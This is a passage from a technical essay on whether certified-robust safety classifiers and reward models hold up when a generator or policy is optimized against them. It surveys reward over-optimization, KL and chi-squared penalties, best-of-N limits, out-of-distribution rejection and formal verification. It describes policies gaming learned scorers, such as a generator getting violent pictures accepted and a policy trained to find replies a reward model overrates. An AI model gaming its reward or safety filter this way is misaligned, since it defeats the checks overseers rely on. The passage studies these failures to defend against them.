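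Mangal and colleagues make a broader argument for necessity. They describe a model that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. An explanation of that label would show that the model relies on something irrelevant to the difference between cats and dogs. They argue that an adversarial example shows the same fault, because a meaningless change has altered the label, and that a model using only sound concepts should therefore have no adversarial examples.

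The argument does not work in reverse, and its own example shows why. Adding or removing a tennis ball usually changes a picture by much more than any current certified radius. A classifier that relies on tennis balls could therefore be certified at every photograph in the test set, and a policy trained to get the verdict "dog" could still get it by adding a ball.

There is evidence that robustness changes what optimization produces. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues generated pictures by changing random starting images to raise a classifier's score for a chosen category. The classifier was adversarially trained but had no certificates. The results were recognizable pictures of the category, even though the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure makes imperceptible, meaningless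 changes, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

This is the best reason to hope that a robust safety classifier would guide a generator toward safe pictures. If invisible changes can't raise the score much, the generator has to make visible ones, and these may be the changes people wanted. Santurkar and colleagues' measurements give some reason for caution. On ImageNet, their pictures had a higher Inception Score, which depends on another network's confidence in its classifications, than those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time (259 against 233). But their pictures did much worse on a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones statistically (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better).

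Santurkar and colleagues attribute the difference to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks too. This makes those networks more confident in their classifications, which raises the Inception Score. Optimizing a robust classifier's score therefore produced both real features and an inflated Inception Score.

They also found a case like the tennis ball example. Some robust classifiers trained to distinguish horses from zebras had learned to rely on the background, so raising the score did not meaningfully turn one animal into the other. If the harmless pictures in a safety classifier's training set were mostly taken in daylight, a generator might likewise learn to raise the score of a picture of a stabbing by brightening it.

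### Small and large amounts of optimization

A small Lipschitz constant fully protects against an optimizer that can only make small changes. With *L* = 1, a search that starts at a violent anchor with a score of −0.5 must change the picture by at least 0.5 before the classifier accepts it, and by at least 1.7 to reach a score of 1.2. A search limited to a total change of 0.3 would fail against this classifier, but it could easily defeat the ordinary network that Brau and colleagues examined, whose margin vanished within a change of about 0.07.

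More steps remove this protection. A search that takes 300 steps of 0.1 in roughly one direction can move 30 units, more than half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. A generator's parameters change gradually during training, but two successive outputs can be far apart in pixel space. A limit on how fast the score rises along a path is therefore of little use against a policy that can produce distant images without passing through the ones between.

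When a filter keeps the best of a larger set of candidates, the set is more likely to include an exploit. If a generator produced a violent picture with a very high score once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 10 candidates would have about a 1% chance of including one, and a set of 10,000 would almost certainly include one. If a more robust classifier gave high scores to only a tenth as many violent pictures, those chances would fall to 0.1% and 63%, but a set of 100,000 would again almost certainly include one. Making exploits ten times rarer lets the developer filter about ten times as many candidates at the same risk.

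*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared three attacks on a language reward model without certificates. Two made small changes to existing replies, one by swapping words for synonyms and the other by changing the style. The third used reinforcement learning to train a policy to find replies that the target model overrated. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. An attack counted as a strict success if the target model scored the reply above average and the larger model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The table gives results on 128 prompts not used to train the policy.

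| Attack | Success, looser criterion | Success, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the style | 0% | 0% |
| Swapping synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, continued for three times the best number of steps | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Policy trained to find overrated replies | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tested only small changes would have seen no strict failures and might have thought the reward model safe to optimize. Bukharin and colleagues note that the first two attacks were designed for weaker models, so their failure may overstate how well the reward model withstands small changes. The result for ordinary training supports a defender who expects only modest optimization, since even three times the best number of steps rarely produced a strict failure. The policy that always succeeded, by contrast, was rewarded for replies that a second reward model scored low, which steered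 it directly toward the target's errors.

More robust reward models also seem to slow a policy's drift. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters against an ordinary reward model and against versions with medium and strong adversarial training. The KL divergence per token tended to be lower the stronger the reward model's adversarial training. In one comparison, a language model judge preferred the policy trained against the strong version in 57.7% of cases and the original model in 37.3%.

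A policy drifts less when its reward model is harder to satisfy, whether through exploitation or real improvement, so reduced drift does not by itself show reduced exploitation. The judge's preferences are better evidence, although the judge is also a learned model that a policy might mislead. Those preferences did not differ to a statistically significant degree between medium and strong adversarial training, so the extra robustness reduced drift without measurably improving quality.

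## Limiting how far the policy may move

A developer who cannot extend the certificates to the policy's outputs can restrict the policy instead. Most restrictions limit how far the policy may move from a reference policy, here the image generator before training against the classifier. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's outputs is a false acceptance, meaning a violent picture that the classifier accepts. The developer can then compare restrictions by calculating how common false acceptances could become at worst under each.

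### Four restrictions and their worst cases

The strictest option is to release an output only if it lies within the certified radius of a harmless anchor. If the true label is constant within each radius, this rule never accepts a harmful output. But new images are usually far outside every radius, so the generator could release little except near-copies of labelled images.

A cap on KL divergence allows much more. Let *q* be the probability of a false acceptance under the reference policy and *p* its probability under the trained policy. The cheapest way to get from *q* to *p*, in KL divergence, is to make every false acceptance *p*/*q* times as likely and scale down all other outputs equally. This costs

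*p* · ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) · ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With *q* at one in a million, a cap of 1 nat permits any *p* up to about 9.5%, and a cap of 10 nats permits any *p* up to about 76%. A policy that produces only false acceptances has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, so a cap above that does not limit *p*.

Best-of-N sampling can return a false acceptance only if at least one of the N candidates from the reference policy is a false acceptance, which has a probability of at most N · *q*. For 1,000 candidates, this bound is 0.1%, regardless of how the classifier scores them. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. A KL cap of 5.9 nats alone would allow a false-acceptance probability of about 48%.

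A classifier can also reject by default and accept only pictures that resemble its training data. This removes false acceptances far from the data, but it does not limit how often the policy produces any that remain.

| Restriction | Largest possible share of false acceptances |
|---|---|
| Only outputs within the certified radius of a harmless anchor | 0%, if true labels are constant within the radius |
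| KL divergence at most 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| KL divergence at most 1 nat | 9.5% |
| KL divergence at most 5.9 nats | 48% |
| KL divergence at most 10 nats | 76% |
| Best of 1,000 reference samples | 0.1% |
| Rejection by default | 100%, if any false acceptance remains near the data |

### Why a KL cap permits so much

KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. In the worst case under a 1-nat cap, each false acceptance becomes about 95,000 times as likely. The logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and false acceptances make up 9.5% of the trained policy's outputs, so they add about 1.09 to the average. All the other outputs become slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.09 and brings the total to 1 nat.

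Best-of-N sampling cannot make any picture more than N times as likely as before, because it can select a picture only if that picture is among the N candidates. A KL cap that gave the same 0.1% guarantee would have to be about 0.006 nats, a thousandth of the KL divergence that best-of-1,000 sampling can produce.

The ratio limit depends on drawing the candidates independently from the reference policy. It doesn't hold for a search that uses each score to choose the next candidate, or for blockwise best-of-N, which builds a text in pieces and keeps the best of N continuations each time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* reports that the blockwise version generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an N ten times smaller. But with ten pieces and N = 10, a text can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. Retraining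 the generator on its selected outputs also raises the limit. Even if it imitated them perfectly, a second round of best-of-1,000 would raise the limit from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of a million.

The rate of one in a million also has to hold for each prompt. If it is only an average over all prompts, the rate for fight scenes could be one in 1,000. For those prompts, best-of-1,000 sampling could then return a false acceptance 63% of the time.

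Large values of N are a poor trade-off because the limit on false acceptances grows much faster than the best score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 candidates scores on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The limit on false acceptances rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, while the best score, which may itself be wrong, rises by only 1.4 standard deviations.

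A developer who needs the classifier only to accept or reject outputs can avoid most of this risk by drawing samples until one passes and releasing that one. If the classifier accepts half of the reference policy's outputs, this at most doubles the probability of any picture, so the rate of false acceptances rises to two in a million. Releasing the highest-scoring sample instead adds risk because it favours the pictures that the classifier overrates most.

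### Establishing a rate of one in a million

All these figures assume that the developer knows the reference rate. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in a million, people would have to label about 3 million reference outputs and find no false acceptances. At five seconds per picture, that is about 4,200 hours of work, or two years for one full-time labeller. If they found one, they would need about 4.7 million labels in total.

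Labelling errors make this harder. The five-worker vote that Song and colleagues used was right on 99.6% of ordinary handwritten digits. At that error rate, about 12,000 of 3 million pictures would be labelled wrongly. Rechecking the pictures marked violent can catch those marked wrongly, but a violent picture that the labellers missed looks the same in the results as a safe one.

The number of labelled outputs limits how large N can be. If none of *n* labelled outputs is a false acceptance, the reference rate is below about 3/*n*, and the rate under best-of-N sampling is below about 3N/*n*. With 30,000 labels, a developer could therefore bound the rate at about 0.1% for the best of 10, but the bound for the best of 10,000 would be about 100%, which is useless.

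Testing the filter itself requires far fewer labels. If people label 3,000 outputs selected by best-of-1,000 sampling and find none unsafe, the developer can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is below 0.1%. This is the same guarantee with a thousandth of the labels, although the generator still has to produce 3 million candidates. This guarantee applies only to the filter as tested, whereas one based on the rate measured on the reference policy holds for any way of ranking the candidates.

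### How over-optimization grows with KL divergence

The worst cases above assume that the optimizer finds the false acceptances. Experiments on language models show what ordinary optimization does at a given KL divergence. The best-known are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which systematically measured the decline in quality.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labelers, who would have cost too much. The paper trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of replies. It then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

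The gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β as constants fitted to the data, the curves were

best-of-N: *R* = *d* · (α − β · *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* · (α − β · ln *d*).

The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second returns to it at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

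Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to raise or lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. They noted that a well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially with little KL divergence, as the 9.5% figure illustrates. In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warned that this finding might depend on the training settings.

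Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, produced the same kind of curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

These curves describe average quality. A developer who stopped training at the peak would maximize that average, but false acceptances could already be much more common than under the reference policy.

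*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the useful amount of optimization to the amount of training data. In its model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a policy with a KL budget of *K* can raise the average true reward by at most σ · √(2*K*). The amount of data also limits the gain. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of *K* or of ln *M*, whichever is smaller.

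They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, trained without label noise, the predicted form, the square root of ln *M*, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. ln *M* itself explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The predicted form fit significantly better than ln *M* for the two larger proxies without label noise. All the experiments used samples from a fixed reference policy, so none tested a policy whose parameters change during training.

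Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with ln *M*. For 300,000 comparisons, ln *M* is about 12.6, and a KL cap of 12.6 nats would by itself permit 93% false acceptances in the running example. This doesn't contradict their result, which limits how much a policy can gain but not how much harm it can do. A developer should therefore not use a budget chosen for average quality as a safety limit.

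### When the errors have heavy tails

How well a KL penalty limits damage depends on how extreme the scorer's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned score as the sum of true value and error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The paper shows that in this case some policies achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet have no more true value than it does.

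For example, suppose the probability of an error above *t* is 1/*t*². Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million and average 2,000. A policy that raises their probability to one in a thousand increases its average score by about 2, with a KL divergence of 0.006 nats. If it instead raises the probability of errors above a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, it gets the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. With a light tail, where the probability falls exponentially, larger errors become rare too quickly for the required divergence to shrink in this way. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) likewise uses the tails of the reward under the reference policy to bound how far a given KL divergence can shift the average reward.

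Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit. They concede that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. It probably fails for safety classifiers too, since their mistakes are likely to cluster in particular kinds of violent picture.

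They also examined two open reward models for language and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text found a string that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the reference model would almost never produce it. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher. This suggests that a KL penalty would discourage that exploit, though a different search might find one that the reference model is more likely to produce.

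Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents this failure, and a safety classifier's score is easy to bound. Bounding the score also limits probability ratios. The policy that maximizes its average score minus λ times its KL divergence from the reference policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor proportional to *e*^(score/λ). If scores run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than *e*^(1/λ) times as likely as under the reference policy. With λ = 0.2, that factor is about 148, which would limit false acceptances to 0.015%. With λ = 0.05, it is about 485 million, which gives no useful limit.

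This is a much better guarantee than a KL cap gives, but it applies only to the exact optimum of the penalized objective. Reinforcement learning approximates that optimum, so the trained generator might exceed the limit. The developer would still have to label its outputs to find out.

### Chi-squared penalties

A penalty that rises faster with the probability ratio than KL divergence does would discourage exploits more strongly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio minus 1 over the trained policy's outputs. If an output has become 95,000 times as likely, its new probability is multiplied by 11.5 in the KL average and by about 95,000 in the chi-squared average.

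If the chi-squared divergence is at most *C*, the probability of a false acceptance is at most *q* + √(*C* · *q* · (1 − *q*)). In the running example, a cap of 1 limits this probability to about 0.1%. Best-of-1,000 sampling can have a chi-squared divergence of about 499, and a cap at that level limits the probability to 2.2%. This is 22 times the limit for best-of-1,000 sampling itself, but far below the 48% that the corresponding KL cap allows.

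Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to bound true reward. They assume that the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation of *r* on the reference policy's behaviour. If the learned reward rises by *P* standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(*P* − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)) / *r*

standard deviations. For *r* = 0.9, *P* = 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the guaranteed rise is 0.70. If the policy needs a divergence of 25 to achieve the same *P*, the bound is negative and the true reward may have fallen.

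Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. For the first example, this raises the guarantee from 0.70 to 0.77. They also train policies directly against that worst case and report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. They stress that the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be for behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

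The correlation is a weak basis for safety. A classifier that is wrong about one picture in a million can still have a correlation of almost 1 with the true label on ordinary outputs, as long as violent pictures are not too rare. The bounds also concern average reward, which a small share of violent pictures might barely affect.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, choosing the best penalty strength for each. In the language task, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The policy scored 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training with no penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the last two scores is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty.

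The larger differences came from what the penalty measured. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, each insulin dose could stay close to the reference policy's while the small differences added up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on the doses left the true reward no better than the reference policy's. A chi-squared penalty on the states the policy reached and the doses it gave in them closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. For a generator that produces each picture in a single step, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent, so this benefit applies only to systems that act over many steps.

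### Steering away from sharp maxima

Some methods address reward hacking without keeping the policy near a reference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the learned reward, where a slight change to the output makes the score drop. Their method penalizes the squared length of the gradient, the vector that training uses to update the policy. The penalty biases training toward flat maxima, where small changes to the policy make little difference to the reward. They estimate it by computing the gradient, shifting the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again.

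The theoretical argument is that if the true reward changes only gradually, a learned reward with a sharp peak must be wrong somewhere near that peak. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it does not apply directly to the language models used in the experiments. For the instruction task, the table reports how often a judge preferred the policy's replies to reference replies. For the arithmetic task, it reports accuracy on school problems after training with a language model as judge.

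| Task and policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Arithmetic, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Arithmetic, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

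The arithmetic results are stronger evidence because the correct answer does not depend on the judge. In the instruction task, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so any mistakes it made consistently would not show up in the win rates.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference to the current policy. On a summarization task, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, a gain they attribute to flatter maxima. But resets weaken any limit on how far the policy can move from the original. By their analysis, *i* rounds ideally give the same result as one round with the penalty divided by *i*. With scores from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.2, the limit on the probability ratio rises from 148 after one round to about 3.3 million after three, which is too loose to rule anything out in the running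 example.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty might favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, and could then even cause reward hacking. They did not see this happen and know of no learned reward with such maxima. The image classifiers that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked had wide regions of wrong verdicts, although a region that is flat in pixel space need not be flat in the policy's parameters. Certified training makes a classifier's score change slowly as its input changes, so its remaining errors may be flatter than usual. The gradient penalty could therefore be least useful with a certified classifier. Ono and colleagues' SignCert-PO has a similar weakness, since it gives full weight to stable errors.

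### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures by default

The remaining restriction acts on the classifier. Hein and colleagues had shown that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), Meinke and Hein proposed to remedy this by adding two density models, each a mixture of normal distributions. These estimate how likely an input is to come from familiar data or from a much broader background distribution.

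The final confidence is a weighted average of the network's own confidence and an even split between the classes. The even split gets more weight as the background density grows relative to the familiar density. The familiar density falls off faster with distance than the background density, so confidence must approach an even split far from the data, whichever direction an optimizer moves. The densities have explicit formulas, so a developer can also calculate an upper limit on confidence for a whole ball of inputs.

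For a safety classifier with two verdicts, let ρ be the familiar density divided by the background density, with both kinds of input equally common beforehand, and let *c* be the network's confidence that a picture is safe. The combined confidence is

(ρ · *c* + 0.5) / (ρ + 1).

If acceptance requires 90% confidence, ρ must be at least 4 even when the network is completely certain. The policy therefore cannot get a picture accepted just by raising the network's score.

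How much this excludes depends on the widths of the two densities. Suppose both are normal distributions centred on one harmless anchor, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 for each of the 3,072 values. The ratio ρ is then at least 4 up to a distance of about 7.5 from the anchor. Unlike the certified radius of 0.5, that distance is large enough to allow new pictures. It also allows the knife in the earlier example, which changed ten pixels and moved the picture a distance of 5.5. Within the familiar region, the developer still depends on the network to detect the knife, and training can still concentrate the policy's outputs on pictures where the network misses it.

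Later methods combine rejection with robustness certificates. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses bound propagation to prove that confidence stays low throughout a small ball around an unfamiliar image. Each proof covers only its own ball, so it leaves the space between tested images uncertified, just as a certificate at an anchor does. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), by the same three researchers, combines a certified detector of unfamiliar images with an ordinary classifier. It also proves that confidence cannot stay high arbitrarily far from the data, but this guarantee may take effect only outside the fixed range of pixel values.

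Rejecting unfamiliar pictures by default also blocks some harmless ones. If the familiar data are photographs, the classifier may reject a harmless line drawing simply because it is a drawing. The developer can estimate how often this happens by collecting harmless pictures in the styles that users want and counting how many the classifier rejects. Adding drawings to the familiar data would let the harmless ones through, but it would also make violent drawings familiar, so people would have to label enough drawings of both kinds for the network to tell them apart.

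## Covering everything the policy can reach

KL caps, filters and penalties limit how often a policy produces false acceptances. To rule out every false acceptance, a developer has to check the whole reachable output set. That requires a description of the set, a cover of small cells, the true label of each cell, and a proof that neither the classifier's verdict nor the true label changes within a cell. If the classifier then rejects every cell whose true label is unsafe, no amount of training or search can produce a false acceptance.

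A certified anchor provides one such cell if the true label is constant within the anchor's radius. Whether a developer can collect enough anchors depends mostly on how many independent ways the outputs can vary.

### The size of image space and text space

In the running example, every image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube whose sides have length 1, so the cube has a volume of 1. A ball of radius *r* in *n* dimensions has volume

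π^(*n*/2) · *r*ⁿ / Γ(*n*/2 + 1),

where Γ(*n*/2 + 1) is the factorial of *n*/2 when *n* is even. For *n* = 3,072 and *r* = 0.5, the volume is about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰. Even if they don't overlap, the 10,000 certified balls fill less than one part in 10⁴³⁸⁶ of image space, and a full cover would need at least 10⁴³⁹⁰ of them.

Better certificates would not close this gap, because 10,000 balls reach a total volume of 1 only at a radius of about 13.4. That is more than twice 5.5, the distance at which a knife appeared in the earlier example.

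The numbers are similar for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible replies of 200 tokens. Suppose a certificate allows any three tokens to be replaced. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three positions out of 200 and 49,999³ ways to fill them with different tokens, so each certificate covers about 1.6 × 10²⁰ replies. A million anchors then cover at most about one reply in 10⁹¹⁴. For a million anchors to cover every reply, each certificate would have to allow at least 198 of the 200 tokens to be replaced, and no single label could be correct for all the replies that certificate would cover.

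### When outputs vary in only a few ways

Nearly all of these images are coloured static, though, and nearly all of these replies are strings of unrelated words. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the images a generative model can produce form a much smaller set than pixel space. Such a model turns a short list of numbers, called latents, into an image. A developer could therefore divide the range of each latent into intervals and cover every combination of intervals.

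The table assumes 20 intervals per latent and one human judgement of five seconds per cell.

| Number of latents | Cells | Labelling time for one person without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 33 minutes |
| 4 | 160,000 | 9 days |
| 6 | 64 million | 10 years |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 1.6 million years |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ years |

With four latents, the labelling is a manageable project. With 20, it would take all eight billion people on Earth about 2 billion years.

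Twenty intervals may also be too few. The transfer bound requires each cell to be small enough to limit how far the classifier's score and the true score can diverge within it. Suppose each latent ranges from 0 to 1, and moving one unit in latent space changes the generated picture by at most 20 in pixel distance. For a cell to fit inside a certified radius of 0.5, its corners must then be within 0.025 of its centre. With four latents, that takes 40 intervals per latent, or 2.56 million cells. With 20 latents, the corners of a cell of the same width lie farther from its centre, so each latent needs 90 intervals, which makes about 10³⁹ cells.

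The objection also depends on the policy producing only realistic outputs. The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained produced high-scoring gibberish, which the objection excludes. A developer can ignore the static and the gibberish only if something prevents the policy from producing them, such as a fixed generator that cannot output them.

### Collision-avoidance networks with five inputs

The best-known proofs about whole input regions concern ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, but replaced it with 45 neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. An earlier certification method tested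 the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out errors between the tested points.

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that can rule out violations of a property across a whole region of inputs. A developer writes the property as a formula, such as "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn". The solver then searches the region for an input that violates it. It treats the network as a system of linear equations plus one condition per ReLU unit, which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Trying both cases for every unit could take 2³⁰⁰ attempts, so the solver adjusts a candidate solution and splits into cases only when repeated adjustments to a unit fail. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often settle all the others. If it exhausts the cases without finding a violation, the property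 holds throughout the region.

The running times varied widely. The solver took about 3.5 hours in total to prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It took about 110 hours to prove that 41 networks keep the score for "clear of conflict" within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and it ran out of time on four more. The solver used ordinary computer arithmetic with checks on rounding errors, so the proofs were not fully rigorous.

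The same networks now serve as a standard test (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, so that the whole set would fit in six hours.

Each ACAS Xu formula gives the correct answer for every point in its region, so nobody has to label cells. Writing the right formula can still be difficult. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The solver correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the requirement turned out to be unnecessary. People later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

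The competition's other tests show that proofs covering a whole region are largely confined to networks with few inputs. One group, on safety certificates for control systems, requires a property to hold everywhere in the system's state space, which has two to six dimensions. Another test uses vision transformers with 3,072 inputs, the same image size as in the running example. For these, a tool has to prove only that the classification of individual photographs stays the same when each value changes by up to 1/255. The proposers also had to shrink the transformers to two or three layers, and the smaller networks classify only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly.

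### A camera replaced by a generator

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies low-dimensional methods to a network that reads images. The network steers an aircraft along a runway using greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing. It estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a fixed rule uses these estimates to set the steering angle. Dividing each pixel's range into 20 intervals would give more than 10¹⁶⁶ cells across the 128 pixels.

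A trained generator draws the runway as the camera would see it, given the aircraft's distance and heading and two latent variables for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting the generator's output to the steering network produces a single network with four inputs.

Katz and colleagues divided distance and heading into 128 intervals each, which gave 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to compute the smallest and largest steering commands possible for any aircraft state in the cell and any latents in the allowed range. They then used the equations of motion to determine which cells the aircraft could reach next, and worked backwards from the runway's edges to find every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

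The proof succeeded for all starting positions on the runway when the heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive for some cells near the edges where the aircraft was pointing outwards. A second proof showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would be near the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there.

These results depended on several simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original pictures were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels. Katz and colleagues also replaced their first generator with a simpler network trained to imitate it, because most verifiers could not handle the original. The generator often produced flawed pictures near the limits of its latents, so they cut each latent's range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible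 latent combinations from the proof.

The cut is reasonable for a camera, which has no tendency to produce flawed pictures. A policy that chose the latents itself and was rewarded for a high score might pick them from the excluded 36% unless the system enforced the narrower range.

The proof also covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the Euclidean distance from each training picture to the nearest one it could produce. They found that one version of the generator had failed to learn large parts of the centre-line markings. A proof using that version would have left out many ordinary views of the runway.

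### Braking for an obstacle

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies a similar method to a car that must brake before hitting an obstacle. It divides the possible combinations of the car's speed and distance from the obstacle into 10,000 cells. The camera pictures are 32 by 32 pixels. An earlier verifier had left more than a third of the cells undecided for grey pictures.

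| Pictures and verifier | Cells proven safe | Cells with a failure found | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure first simulates many starting states in a cell to look for a failure. If it finds none, it bounds all the states the car could reach, splits the cell when the bounds are too loose, and works backwards from collisions. Cells that the earlier verifier had left undecided took nearly all of the 1,043 GPU-hours for grey pictures. For colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues had so far analysed only three of the 1,825 undecided cells, and they estimate that the full set would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

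Verification speed also depends on the network's type and size. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells when a convolutional network processed the colour pictures, 55 with a similarly sized network that used attention, and 10 with a larger attention network. The larger network estimated distances more than twice as accurately, so the developer would have had to give up accuracy to get proofs faster. The same difficulty would probably arise on a larger scale with a safety classifier built as a standard transformer.

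For the colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues used a generator whose latents represent physical conditions such as lighting. A range of latents therefore corresponds to a definite range of conditions, unlike a range of random inputs to an ordinary image generator. Their generator also reproduced unseen pictures more faithfully than an earlier one with 130 times as many parameters.

The generator's pictures are still far from exact. The typical error was 0.118 per colour value, which gives a distance of about 6.5 over 3,072 values, or 3.3 on the running example's scale if the generator's pixel values run from −1 to 1. Both are well outside a certified radius of 0.5. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the generator with the camera it replaces. The pictures in this comparison came from a driving simulator.

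Local robustness can still contribute to proofs of this kind. Mangal and colleagues cite formal analyses of vision-based systems in which a more robust perception network made the whole system provably safer.

### When the generator is the system in training

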